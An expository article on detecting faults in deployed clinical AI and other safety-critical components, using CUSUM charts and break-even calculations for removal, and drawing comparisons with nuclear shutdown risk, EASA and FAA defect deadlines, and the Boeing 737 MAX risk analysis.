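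Heavy reliance on a model can also make its faults harder to detect. If staff treat nearly every patient with a high score, hardly any untreated patients remain to check those scores against. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, over-trust could delay the detection of a failing model.

Operators can test directly whether the component's predictions are altering outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses a set number of cases for an intervention test and returns a yes or no. Operators can repeat the test at intervals, since the answer may change. Shadow running avoids the problem by hiding alerts from staff so they cannot act on them, but patients then lose any benefit the alerts brought.

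### Adding up the evidence with a CUSUM chart

Once outcomes arrive, someone has to decide when a run of errors is more than bad luck. Monthly error counts are a poor guide because the good weeks before a mid-month fault dilute its effect. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the evidence case by case. The user first chooses a normal error rate, p₀, and a rate bad enough to need action, p₁. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (Flynn and Yoo, 2019) gives the procedure, which works as follows for simple right-or-wrong cases.

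1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After an error, add ln(p₁/p₀).
3. After a correct case, add ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is a small negative number.
4. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, h.

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* uses the same weights to monitor surgeons. Without the reset, a long good record would offset the first failures caused by a new fault and delay its detection.

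Suppose the errors of an image-reading model rise from 2% to 4%. Each error adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693, and each correct case subtracts 0.021. It takes about 34 correct cases to cancel one error. At the normal rate there are 49 correct cases for every error, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At 4% there are only 24, and the sum rises on average by

0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079 per case.

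Flynn and Yoo show that with a threshold of h, the average number of cases between false alarms is at least eʰ. A threshold of ln(10,000) = 9.2 therefore guarantees an average of at least 10,000. Detecting the change then takes about 9.2 / 0.0079 = 1,160 cases. By then the model has made about 46 errors, 23 more than it would have made at its old rate. Their upper limit on the average delay, assuming the least favourable history before the change, is about 1,470 cases.

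The guarantee is very conservative. A fuller calculation for these two error rates gives a true average of about two million cases between false alarms. An operator who would accept one false alarm per 10,000 cases could use a threshold of about 4 and find the fault in less than half the time. The table converts both settings to days for a busy hospital with 400 cases a day and a quiet one with 20.

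| Threshold | Average cases between false alarms | Cases to detect the change | Busy hospital | Quiet hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | At least 10,000; in fact about 2 million | About 1,160 | 3 days | 58 days |
| 4.0 | About 10,000 | 400 to 500 | About 1 day | 20 to 25 days |

The lower threshold seems better when a hospital has few charts, but it produces too many false alarms when there are many. A hospital might have 50 charts, for different models and groups of patients, each receiving 400 cases a day. A threshold of 4 would then produce about two false alarms every day, and staff would soon ignore them. A threshold of 9.2 would produce one every few months.

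These times don't include the wait to confirm whether the model was right. If that takes three weeks, the busy hospital's three days become 24, and the quiet hospital's 58 become 79. The busy hospital would gain most from faster confirmation, for example by having a second radiologist read a sample of scans the next day, while the quiet one mainly needs more cases.

A quiet hospital could get enough cases by pooling its results with other hospitals. Twenty quiet hospitals together see 400 cases a day, and in three days they could detect a fault they all share. But if the fault affects only one hospital, the pooled error rate rises from 2% to 2.1%. The pooled chart climbs steadily only when the error rate exceeds about 2.9%, so it would probably never detect the problem. Hospitals should keep a pooled chart to detect faults in the model and separate charts to detect local causes.

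A better formula won't shorten the wait by much. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate. The proof assumes that the user knows the distribution of the data before and after the change, but a hospital with a new model rarely knows both. Larger faults are much quicker to find. A chart designed for a jump from 2% to 8% needs about 175 cases at the 9.2 threshold.

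### Monitoring clinical AI in practice

Few hospitals can expect a chart like this to come with the product. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and calls for tests with stated rates of false alarms and missed faults.

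They would ask separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin. This is sensible because the data can change with little effect on the predictions, as clearly happened with Clalit's blood test. Staff can answer the question about data early because it doesn't require outcomes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 100 CT images a day and raised the share of unsuitable images from below 1% to between 3% and 5%. A CUSUM chart flagged the change within two days. A conventional control chart also flagged it in the first few days, but most of the following days fell back within its limits, so staff could easily have dismissed the flag as a blip.

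*State of the AI* describes a radiology department that runs daily automated checks for technical failures in its own models and reviews usage, failures and data drift weekly. Such monitoring can prompt the tests for the four causes weeks before outcomes are known, though it cannot show that a patient was harmed.

An alarm is a reason to investigate, but investigating sometimes reveals no lasting problem. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used CUSUM to track the gap in BEACON's accuracy between men and women. In early February 2026, the CUSUM statistic reached 0.231, just above the warning level of 0.225, and then fell. The researchers attribute the spike to some of the 18-day periods having few patients. Removing the model on that evidence alone would have been hasty, but the same gap over the next few periods would have made a much stronger case for restricting it.

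Some clinical systems now use an AI judge to grade their outputs, so a rising error count may mean either that the clinical model has deteriorated or that a vendor has updated the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores on these cases change, the judge has changed. The fixed cases cannot show whether the judge is still reliable for current patients, so clinicians also have to review new cases themselves.

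## Comparing the risk of keeping it with the risk of removing it

The operator has to decide what to do with the component while engineers are still running these tests. By then, the operator will have some idea of how likely a fault is, how much harm it would do and how long a repair would take, and can use a short calculation to compare these with the risks of removal.

### The break-even time

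The calculation has four inputs:

- q is the probability that the component is faulty.
- f is the rate of serious harm if it is faulty, in expected cases per day beyond what a sound component would cause.
- s is the one-off risk from the handover.
- b is the extra harm per day because the fallback does the job less well than a sound component.

If the repair takes T days, keeping the component until then adds a risk of qfT, and removing it adds s + bT. The two are equal at the break-even time:

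T = s / (qf − b)

Keeping the component is safer if the repair will arrive sooner than this, and removing it is safer if the repair will arrive later. If qf is no greater than b, the fallback is expected to do at least as much harm each day as the suspect component, so removing the component is never safer.

Suppose a hospital estimates a 0.3 probability that its deterioration alert is faulty. A faulty alert would cause one extra serious harm every 50 days, so f is 0.02. Switching to manual checks has a 1% chance of causing a serious harm during the changeover, so s is 0.01. After that, manual checks would cause one more serious harm every 1,000 days than a sound alert would, so b is 0.001. The break-even time is 0.01 / (0.006 − 0.001) = 2 days.

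If the repair is due tomorrow, keeping the alert adds a risk of 0.006 and removing it adds 0.011. If the repair is a week away, keeping it adds 0.042 and removing it adds 0.017. If further tests lower q to 0.05, then qf is 0.001, the same as b, and there is no break-even time.

| Input (value in the example) | Break-even if halved | Break-even in the example | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
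| q (0.3) | 5 days | 2 days | 0.9 days |
| f (0.02) | 5 days | 2 days | 0.9 days |
| s (0.01) | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
| b (0.001) | 1.8 days | 2 days | 2.5 days |

Changing q has the same effect as changing f because only their product matters. The break-even time grows quickly as qf approaches b, from 10 days when q is 0.1 to 50 days when q is 0.06.

For a component that gives advice people can do without, s is close to zero, and so is the break-even time as long as qf exceeds b. For a robotaxi at speed, s is very large during the few seconds it takes to reach a safe place, but small once the car has parked. The operator should therefore redo the calculation whenever the situation changes. If the hospital could switch over at three in the morning with an s of 0.002, the break-even time from that moment would be 0.4 days.

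If the repair will take longer than the break-even time, removing the component at once adds less risk than waiting and removing it later. Suppose the repair will take five days. Removing the alert at once adds a risk of 0.015, and keeping it throughout adds 0.030. Keeping it for two days and then removing it adds 0.025, because the hospital bears the risk of two days with the suspect alert as well as the risk of the handover.

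Waiting makes sense when it brings information. If the repair will take four days, removing the alert at once adds a risk of 0.014. Suppose a six-hour replay test could settle whether the alert is faulty. Keeping the alert during the test adds a risk of 0.0015, and there is a 30% chance that the hospital will have to remove it afterwards. The total added risk is about 0.0056, less than half the risk of removing it at once. With these numbers, a conclusive test is worth waiting for if it takes less than about 1.7 days. Most tests leave some doubt, so they justify a shorter wait.

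### Reactors with failed cooling equipment

Nuclear engineers developed this comparison for a case in which shutting down a reactor as a precaution can increase the risk. US operating rules typically require a plant to shut down if staff cannot repair failed safety equipment within a set time. But a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant still needs working cooling equipment. If that equipment has failed, shutting down makes the plant depend on it.

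*Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (Mankamo, Kim and Samanta, 1993) compares continued operation with shutdown at Grand Gulf, a boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. It builds on earlier work for a plant in Finland and presents two kinds of curve.

The instantaneous risk curve gives the chance of core damage per unit of time. If the plant stays at power, the curve steps up when staff find the failure, stays level during the repair and then drops back to normal. If the plant shuts down, the curve first rises to a peak, because reducing power can disturb the plant and other systems may fail to start. It then usually falls, since the fuel gives off less and less heat and staff would have more time to recover from a further failure. The curve has another small peak when the plant restarts.

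The cumulative risk curve adds up the instantaneous risk over the repair time. The curve for shutdown starts higher because of the first peak, but it usually climbs more slowly than the curve for staying at power. The break-even time is where the two curves cross. In the formula, the first peak is s and the later level during shutdown is b. The raised level at power is qf, where q is 1 because staff know the equipment has failed.

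The results below cover two systems, each made up of parallel sets of equipment called trains. One system removes heat from the reactor. The other, the standby service water system, carries that heat away and also cools the emergency diesel generators.

| Failed equipment | Risk at power, compared with normal | Break-even time | Risk of shutdown, compared with staying at power for an average repair |
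|---|---|---|---|
| One service water train | 7 times | About 3 days | 2.5 times |
| Two service water trains | 160 times | About 3 days | 2.1 times |
| All three service water trains | 3,600 times | About 14 days | 3.0 times |
| One heat removal train | 1.1 times | About 2 days | 1.9 times |
| Both heat removal trains | 1.7 times | About 6 days | 6.8 times |

Based on the figures, repairs took about half a day on average, and for a repair of that length, shutting down was the riskier choice in all five cases.

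Losing all three service water trains increased the risk at power far more than losing one, but it also lengthened the break-even time from 3 days to 14 because it made shutdown much more dangerous. Without the trains, the plant has no major means of removing heat, and power cuts and instrument air failures are more frequent during shutdown. An operator can also have less reason to remove an AI component quickly when its fault is more serious, if the fault also weakens the fallback.

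Running the plant until the 14-day break-even time would still have been unacceptable, because the cumulative chance of core damage would have reached about one in 3,500, which is very high for a reactor. The comparison only ranks the two choices, and both can be bad. Mankamo and colleagues concluded that the best response to such failures was to repair at least one train quickly.

They also warned against attempting a repair, running out of time and then shutting down, which incurs the risks of both staying at power and shutting down. For failures of two or three service water trains, they suggested that staff assess the repair by the end of the first day. If staff expected to finish repairing one train by the end of the second day, the plant would stay at power. Otherwise it would shut down immediately.

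The hospital's alert shows why such a checkpoint helps when the repair time is uncertain. Suppose the repair has an 80% chance of taking one day and a 20% chance of taking 11, for an average of three days. Removing the alert now adds an expected risk of 0.013, and keeping it until the repair arrives adds 0.018. Keeping it for one day and then removing it only if the repair isn't finished adds just 0.010.

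### How much the answer depends on the estimates

An earlier and simpler calculation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how easily a break-even time can change. In February 1982, a reactor at the McGuire plant lost the ability to inject cooling water at high pressure. An NRC regional office then raised the concern that mandatory shutdown might make a plant less safe.

NRC's *Issue 59* considers a boiling-water reactor that has lost two backup systems for supplying water to the core. The danger is that the main supply, called feedwater, then fails too. NRC estimated a probability of 0.0025 that shutting down would cause feedwater to fail. If the plant stayed at power, feedwater would fail at its usual rate of 0.58 times a year, or about 0.0016 times a day.

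| Choice | Probability of losing feedwater | Core-melt frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt shutdown | 0.0025 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power for 1 day | 0.0016 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power for 1.5 days | 0.0024 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stay at power for 2 days | 0.0032 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two choices are equal when the daily probability has added up to the one-off probability, which takes 0.0025 / 0.0016, or about 1.6 days. The published frequencies cross at the same point. (*Issue 59* prints the two-day probability as 0.32, but twice 0.0016 is 0.0032, and only that value fits the frequency of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.)

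NRC then divided the frequencies by 30. An industry analysis had claimed that the underlying study overestimated the chance of a severe accident by that factor, and the study had counted damage less severe than a core melt. The division lowers the estimated risk of both choices by the same factor, so the break-even time remains 1.6 days.

An error on only one side moves the break-even time, and the figure of 0.0025 probably contains one. NRC started with a rate of 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year during startups and shutdowns. It assumed 12 shutdowns a year, which gives a probability of 0.0058 per shutdown, but rounded this up to about 0.01. It then halved the figure twice, assuming that half the disturbances happen during shutdown and that half of those are complete losses of feedwater. Without the rounding, the final probability is about 0.0015 and the break-even time is 0.9 days, so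 staying at power for one day would be slightly riskier than shutting down, the reverse of NRC's result.

The NRC acknowledged that the result depended heavily on its assumptions about feedwater. It instead settled most of the issue with a new rule that let plants depart from the shutdown requirement in an emergency.

Mankamo, Kim and Samanta are more optimistic in *Risk-Based Evaluation of Allowed Outage Times (AOTs) Considering Risk of Shutdown*, because the comparison depends on relative risks, which are often not very sensitive to uncertain inputs. They tested this by varying the likelihood of a disturbance during shutdown by a factor of three. But they caution that the results depend on many features of the individual plant and do not apply generally.

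The general idea did change nuclear practice. NRC's *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2005) says that engineers wrote most operating rules believing that cold shutdown, with the reactor cooled to 200°F (93°C) or below, was the safest condition. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, NRC and the plant operators recognised that this was wrong. Cooling the plant that far disables its steam-driven systems and puts demands on the equipment that removes heat. The 2005 notice proposed letting operators of boiling-water reactors stop at hot shutdown for many short repairs, usually of two or three days, if they assessed and managed the risk.

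### Estimating the inputs for a learned model

An operator with a suspect model has far less information than Grand Gulf's staff or the NRC. The staff would know which pumps had failed, and the NRC could estimate the rate of feedwater loss from 39 losses in 66 plant-years.

*The probability of a fault.* Nobody can measure q directly, but evidence can discipline the guess. Suppose one update in 20 has introduced a serious fault in the past. If the errors staff have seen since the latest update are eight times as likely with a fault as without one, q rises from 0.05 to about 0.3. The operator can also turn the question round and ask how large q would have to be for removal to be safer:

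q = (s/T + b) / f

With the hospital's other inputs, the threshold is 55% for a one-day repair, 17.5% for a four-day repair and about 7% for a 30-day repair. If one engineer puts q at 25% and another at 60%, both should favour removal when the repair takes four days.

If the suspected fault is new, the rate of serious harm it causes, f, may be unknown. A short clean record is weak evidence that f is low. After ten days without a serious harm, f could still be as high as 0.3 a day at 95% confidence, which is 15 times the value in the example. With f at 0.3 a day and q at 0.3, the break-even time would fall to less than three hours.

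The rate may also change. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that AI typically fails by getting worse rather than by stopping, and that firms should decide in advance how much worse counts as failure. A drifting model may do little harm on the first day and a great deal by the tenth. Suppose f for the hospital's alert starts at zero and rises by 0.01 every day. The break-even time is then almost three days, longer than in the original example. But keeping the alert for a week would add a risk of about 0.074, compared with 0.042 at the constant rate. An operator that extends the wait each day because the previous day went well would badly underestimate the risk.

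*The quality of the fallback.* Some hospitals have measured what happens when clinicians lose AI help, but few operators have such figures for their own staff. Drills give at least a rough value for s. If the fallback is an earlier version of the model, with a 50% chance of having the same fault, removal avoids only half of qf, and the hospital's break-even time rises from 2 days to 5. Mankamo and colleagues recommended checking for shared faults at Grand Gulf by testing the other service water trains if staff could not repair one within a day.

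If 100 hospitals use the same alert and each has its own fallback, both sides of the comparison grow a hundredfold and the break-even time stays at two days. If the hospitals all rely on the same agency for extra nurses, s and b rise, which makes the break-even time longer.

Using many copies also changes how the harm is spread. For a two-day repair, keeping the alert and removing it both lead to an expected 1.2 serious harms across the 100 hospitals. Removing it would usually cause none, one or two, each arising independently at a single hospital. Keeping it has a 70% chance of causing none and a 30% chance of causing about four, because the model is either faulty everywhere or sound everywhere. A health authority that especially wants to avoid the worse outcome has a reason to remove the alert before the break-even calculation alone would justify it.

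*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of such trade-offs on learned models, though it did not study safety-critical systems. It assigns a cost to each wrong prediction, retraining, alert and rollback, and compares seven policies on 13 data streams. No policy was best in every case, but those that retrained often did best when retraining cost little. When retraining cost more, the paper's own policy, which could also raise an alert or roll back, beat three simpler policies on four of the streams, and only within a limited range of costs. Because the experiments treat every wrong prediction as equally costly, the results are of little use for weighing the risk of injuries, but they support working out the costs for each system instead of adopting one rule for all.

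### Who bears the risk

The formula adds up harm regardless of who bears it. A patient who benefits from a deterioration alert on most days may reasonably accept some risk from it, but a road worker gains nothing from a robotaxi passing through the work zone and has not agreed to the risk.

An operator could allow for this by giving extra weight to harm to people who do not benefit. If the hospital's alert put such people at risk and harm to them counted double, the break-even time would fall from 2 days to 0.9. No calculation can establish the right weight, so the operator should state the one it uses. It should apply the same weight to harm caused by removal, since that can hurt bystanders too. For example, the human driver who replaces a robotaxi could hit a pedestrian, who benefits from neither.

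The people who estimate these risks may benefit from a particular answer. NRC valued avoiding one day of shutdown at $300,000 per plant, so owners had a strong reason to prefer low estimates of the risk of staying at power. Mankamo and colleagues identified a less obvious incentive. If the rules allowed more time for several failures than for one, a plant that was running out of time might declare additional failures. They therefore advised against basing the rules on the numerical comparison alone. The operator of an AI system could similarly neglect its fallback, since a worse fallback makes the case for keeping the model look stronger.

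California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving after the work-zone incidents shows how the two sides of a dispute can address different risks. *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* (Dnistran) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's position that its cars are much safer than human drivers. They could both be right. An average over all driving is relevant to b, because people will make some of the lost trips in cars with human drivers, but it is weak evidence about f in a construction zone. Dnistran adds that Waymo's city rides continued, so the decision concerned only the part of the service under suspicion.

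### The case for precaution, and the reply

A supporter of precaution would remove a suspect component without waiting for a break-even calculation. The best argument for this is that one side of the comparison is more uncertain than the other. If the hospital worked without the alert until two years ago and has practised doing so since, it knows s and b fairly well, but f could be almost anything.

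The formula already includes some of this caution if the operator uses the average value of f rather than the most likely one. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a fault would be mild, with an f of 0.002, and a 10% chance that it would be severe, with an f of 0.2. With the most likely value, qf is 0.0006, which is less than b, so removal would never be worthwhile. With the average, 0.0218, the break-even time is 1.8 days, because the unlikely severe case accounts for almost all the expected harm.

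There is also a moral argument for precaution. Someone who puts others at risk for their own benefit should arguably have to show that the risk is acceptable, rather than make the people in danger prove a fault first. This argument is most persuasive when the operator profits from the component and bystanders bear the harm.

Removing a component also puts someone at risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this view of defective medical devices in *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016), where it considers whether patients are better off with or without the device. In one of its simplified examples, a coated implant reduces blood clots by more than 80% and has no comparable alternative. Three of 3,000 implants had malfunctioned and caused blood loss, but no serious injury. Removing the product would have meant cancelling hundreds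 of operations, so it stayed in use while the manufacturer warned surgeons and kept monitoring it. The evidence of safety was still limited, because 3,000 cases without a serious injury are compatible with a true serious-injury rate of up to about one in 1,000.

The recall of the Accufix pacemaker lead, a wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart, shows how dangerous a removal can be. Part of the lead could break and injure the patient, so doctors began removing them. Kawanishi, Brinker and colleagues (1998), in *Spontaneous versus extraction related injuries associated with accufix J-wire atrial pacemaker lead*, attributed six deaths to the defect and 13 to the 4,076 removals, or about one death per 300 removals. A later review, *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, concludes that an impulsive response had caused more fatal complications than the defect. Kawanishi and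 colleagues were more cautious because, without a controlled comparison, they could not tell how many of the patients whose leads were removed would have died if the leads had stayed in.

These examples show that precaution has to apply both to keeping the component and to removing it. An operator that assumes a high value for f because it is unknown should do the same for s and b if nobody has tested the fallback. The case for quick removal is strong when a fault could do great harm and drills have shown that the handover is safe, but weak when the fallback is only a written plan. Officials may also underestimate the harm from removal because it is harder to see. A construction-zone crash has an obvious cause, while a diagnosis delayed three weeks by a longer scan queue may never appear in any statistics.

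A correct decision to keep a component can still end badly. For example, the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve had a metal strut that could break, but replacing the valve required another dangerous operation. In *Decision Guidelines for Prophylactic Replacement of Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valves*, van Gorp, Steyerberg and van der Graaf (2004) calculated life expectancy with and without replacement for 1,330 Dutch patients who were alive in 1992. Replacement increased calculated life expectancy for only 117 of them (9%). Over the next eight years, struts broke in 11 patients, including eight for whom the guidelines had predicted that surgery would shorten life. Most of the breaks occurred among patients who had nothing to gain from surgery because there were more than 1,200 of them, even though each one's risk was small. An operator that keeps a suspect model should record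 its estimates of q, f, s and b at the time, so that if the model later fails, investigators can judge whether the decision was sound when it was made.

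## How long a known defect may stay in service

The break-even time shows which choice is safer, but not whether that choice is safe enough. Aviation regulators therefore also set a deadline for correcting a known defect. They decide how much extra risk an aircraft may carry because of the defect, and divide that amount by the defect's hourly risk.

### The European reaction time

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) derives its deadlines in guidance GM 21.A.3B(d)(4). The figures apply to large passenger aircraft with a defect that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft.

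1. The target is at most one catastrophe from technical causes in ten million flying hours, or 10⁻⁷ an hour. Over a life of 60,000 hours, that comes to a risk of 0.006 for each aircraft.
2. Three quarters of this covers the risk that remains in a sound design. The other quarter, 0.0015, is an allowance for defects that come to light in service.
3. EASA expects about ten such episodes in an aircraft's life. Each may use a tenth of the allowance, which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or about one chance in 6,700.
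4. Dividing this by the defect's catastrophe rate gives the reaction time, the longest average time the defect may remain uncorrected.

The table adds calendar times for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year. Its last column applies a separate limit for large fleets.

| Catastrophe rate from the defect, per hour | Reaction time | Calendar time | Limit for a fleet of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 hours | 12 months | 1,000 hours |
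| 10⁻⁷ | 1,500 hours | 6 months | 500 hours |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 hours | 5 weeks | 100 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 150 hours | 18 days | 50 hours |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 75 hours | 9 days | 25 hours |
| Above 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Ground the aircraft | | |

The reaction time is an average, so some aircraft may wait longer. If mechanics work through a fleet at a steady pace and finish after 300 hours, the average wait is 150 hours, which is acceptable for a defect with a rate of 10⁻⁶.

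EASA ends the table at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, 20 times the target, because division alone would permit flights at far too high a risk. For example, a defect that destroys an aircraft once in 1,000 hours would have a reaction time of nine minutes, and anyone on board during those minutes would face 10,000 times the target risk. Above the table's limit, the aircraft may make only specially authorised flights, without passengers, to return to base.

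The fleet limit allows at most a 0.1 chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet before the correction is complete. With 2,000 aircraft and a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour for each, the fleet's risk grows by 0.002 an hour and reaches 0.1 after 50 hours, which shortens the deadline from 150 hours. The fleet limit is stricter than the limit for a single aircraft whenever more than about 667 aircraft share a defect, whatever the defect's rate.

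Before engineers consult the table, EASA wants every measure taken that would lower the risk immediately, such as inspections, crew drills and route restrictions. Engineers then estimate the remaining risk, using reasonably cautious assumptions, and average it over only the aircraft that may have the defect. Including sound aircraft would lower the average and extend the deadline without making anyone safer.

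The reaction time is also a maximum. An airline that can cheaply correct a defect in a week should not take six months because the table allows it. Regulators can also demand much faster action. In November 2025, EASA required operators of affected Airbus A320s to correct a flight-control computer before the next flight.

The allowance depends on conventions. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes*, a presentation on the method, assumes an aircraft life of 30,000 hours, which halves the allowance to 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ and halves every deadline. Assuming 20 episodes per lifetime instead of ten would have the same effect.

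### The American method

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds up expected deaths across the whole fleet. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* multiplies four quantities:

fleet risk = frequency × exposure × conditional probability × severity

Frequency is how often the failure occurs per flight hour. Exposure is the number of aircraft times the hours each will fly in the period. Conditional probability is the chance that the failure leads to an accident, including the chance that the crew does not cope. Severity is the number of people on board times the share who usually die in that kind of accident.

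For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA counts "weighted events", in which an accident that kills everyone on board counts as one, however many people were aboard. This stops small aircraft from appearing safe merely because they carry few people.

| What the FAA measures | Guideline | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk over the remaining life, if uncorrected | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events | Above this, probably a safety issue |
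| Risk to one person per flight hour, if uncorrected | 10⁻⁷ | Above this, probably a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the correction is complete | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events | Maximum during the repair period |
| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic passenger accident | 1 death or 0.0067 weighted events | Maximum for the initial response |
| Risk to one person per flight hour until correction | 10⁻⁶ | Above this, consider urgent action |
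| The same | 10⁻⁵ | Above this, no passenger service for any period |

The FAA is stricter than EASA about fleets and more lenient about single flights. If a crash would kill all 180 people on an aircraft, the FAA's fleet limit of three expected deaths corresponds to 0.017 expected crashes, a sixth of EASA's fleet limit. The FAA's absolute limit for a single flight is five times EASA's, although it applies to the risk of a person dying rather than the risk of losing the aircraft.

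The handbook is a draft revision. The accompanying FAA policy statement, *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, has "DRAFT" in place of a date. It would replace a 2011 version, and the FAA does not appear to have finalized it. The guidelines do not require the agency to act or prevent it from acting, and the policy has no force of law.

One of the handbook's worked examples shows how much can depend on a single judgement. In an invented fleet, a capacitor in the passenger entertainment system has short-circuited nine times in 8.64 million flight hours, about once per million hours. One of the nine burned through its case. The engineer assumes that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire, and that nine such fires in ten would bring the aircraft down. The probability that a short circuit brings down the aircraft is therefore 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005.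 Over the fleet's remaining 33 years the risk is 0.03 weighted events, above the guideline of 0.02, so the defect needs correcting.

The handbook's text puts the chance of an uncontrollable fire at one in 20, but its worksheet puts it at one in four. Nobody in the example has observed such a fire, so either could be a reasonable guess. With one in four, the lifetime risk rises to 0.15. The time until the fleet would use up the 0.02 allowed during a repair falls from about 13 years, at its current size, to 2.6 years. (The worksheet prints 400 days, which fits neither assumption.)

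### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2018 the FAA applied this method to the Boeing 737 MAX, and the result depended most on a guess about human behavior. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional flight software, not AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed.

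Eight days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order, that reminded pilots how to stop unwanted movements of the tail surface that MCAS controlled. The agency had already decided that the permanent fix was a design change, which it later expected Boeing to finish by July 2019.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* gives the main figures from the FAA's risk analysis. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, according to *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), and its tone is openly critical. FAA engineers prepared the analysis on 3 December 2018. A review board in Seattle considered it on 11 December, and the aircraft stayed in service afterwards. The engineers assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS activated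 when it shouldn't. Even with that assumption and the directive in force, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years if nobody corrected the software.

The projection of 15 crashes was for an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. That is 144,000 aircraft-years, or about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only 387 aircraft were in service by March 2019. If that many flew from December to July, they would fly about 226 aircraft-years, which gives 0.024 expected crashes, or about a one in 40 chance of a crash. At 3,000 flying hours a year, EASA's formula would have allowed about 17 months for a correction, and the FAA expected one within seven months.

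The comfortable deadline depended entirely on crews responding correctly. The next table changes only the share of crews in the FAA's projection that fail to do so.

| Crews that fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes, December to July | Reaction time by EASA's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.024 | 17 months |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.24 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 | 10 days |

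Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to such a problem in four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA about the test. On 17 December 2018, six days after the board met, Boeing told the FAA that it had completed its failure analysis before a design change to MCAS and had not redone the analysis after the change. The company had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one.

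One slow pilot cannot establish a failure rate, but supporting an assumption of 99 successes in 100 takes 299 successes in a row, as with the switch drills. Even a simulator test of 30 crews without a failure would have ruled out a failure rate of one in ten.

The accident record was another warning. Under the draft handbook, engineers should use their estimates to "predict" past accidents and compare the result with what happened. About 240 MAX aircraft were in service when the Lion Air flight crashed. Even if all of them had flown for two full years, the FAA's rate would have implied 0.05 crashes, and there had been one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the earlier crews had no directive to help them and the FAA only did the analysis because of the crash, but a twentyfold gap was still a good reason to question the inputs.

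The deadline also depended on the choice of guideline. The projection implies about 193 deaths per crash. With around 320 aircraft flying, the FAA's own rate would have produced one expected death in about eight weeks, by early February 2019. The later draft handbook sets this as the limit for preventing a second accident. Expected deaths would have reached the ordinary limit of three around May. So even with the optimistic assumption about crews, waiting until July would have exceeded both limits.

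Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which raised the fleet's daily risk by about 60%. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

FAA officials defended the decision in different ways. Stephen Dickson, the agency's administrator, told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later said in written answers that it had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said that "pilots are part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Every airliner relies on its pilots, but that doesn't show how often they would succeed against this particular fault. Bahrami also said he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis.

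### A range instead of a single number

Congress ordered an outside review of the FAA's method in 2020, according to the Inquirer's *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports after Boeing 737 MAX*. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), criticized the FAA's decision guidance for comparing only single estimates of risk with the guidelines. Engineers sometimes changed one input at a time to see the effect, but they did not combine all the important uncertainties and use the resulting range in the decision.

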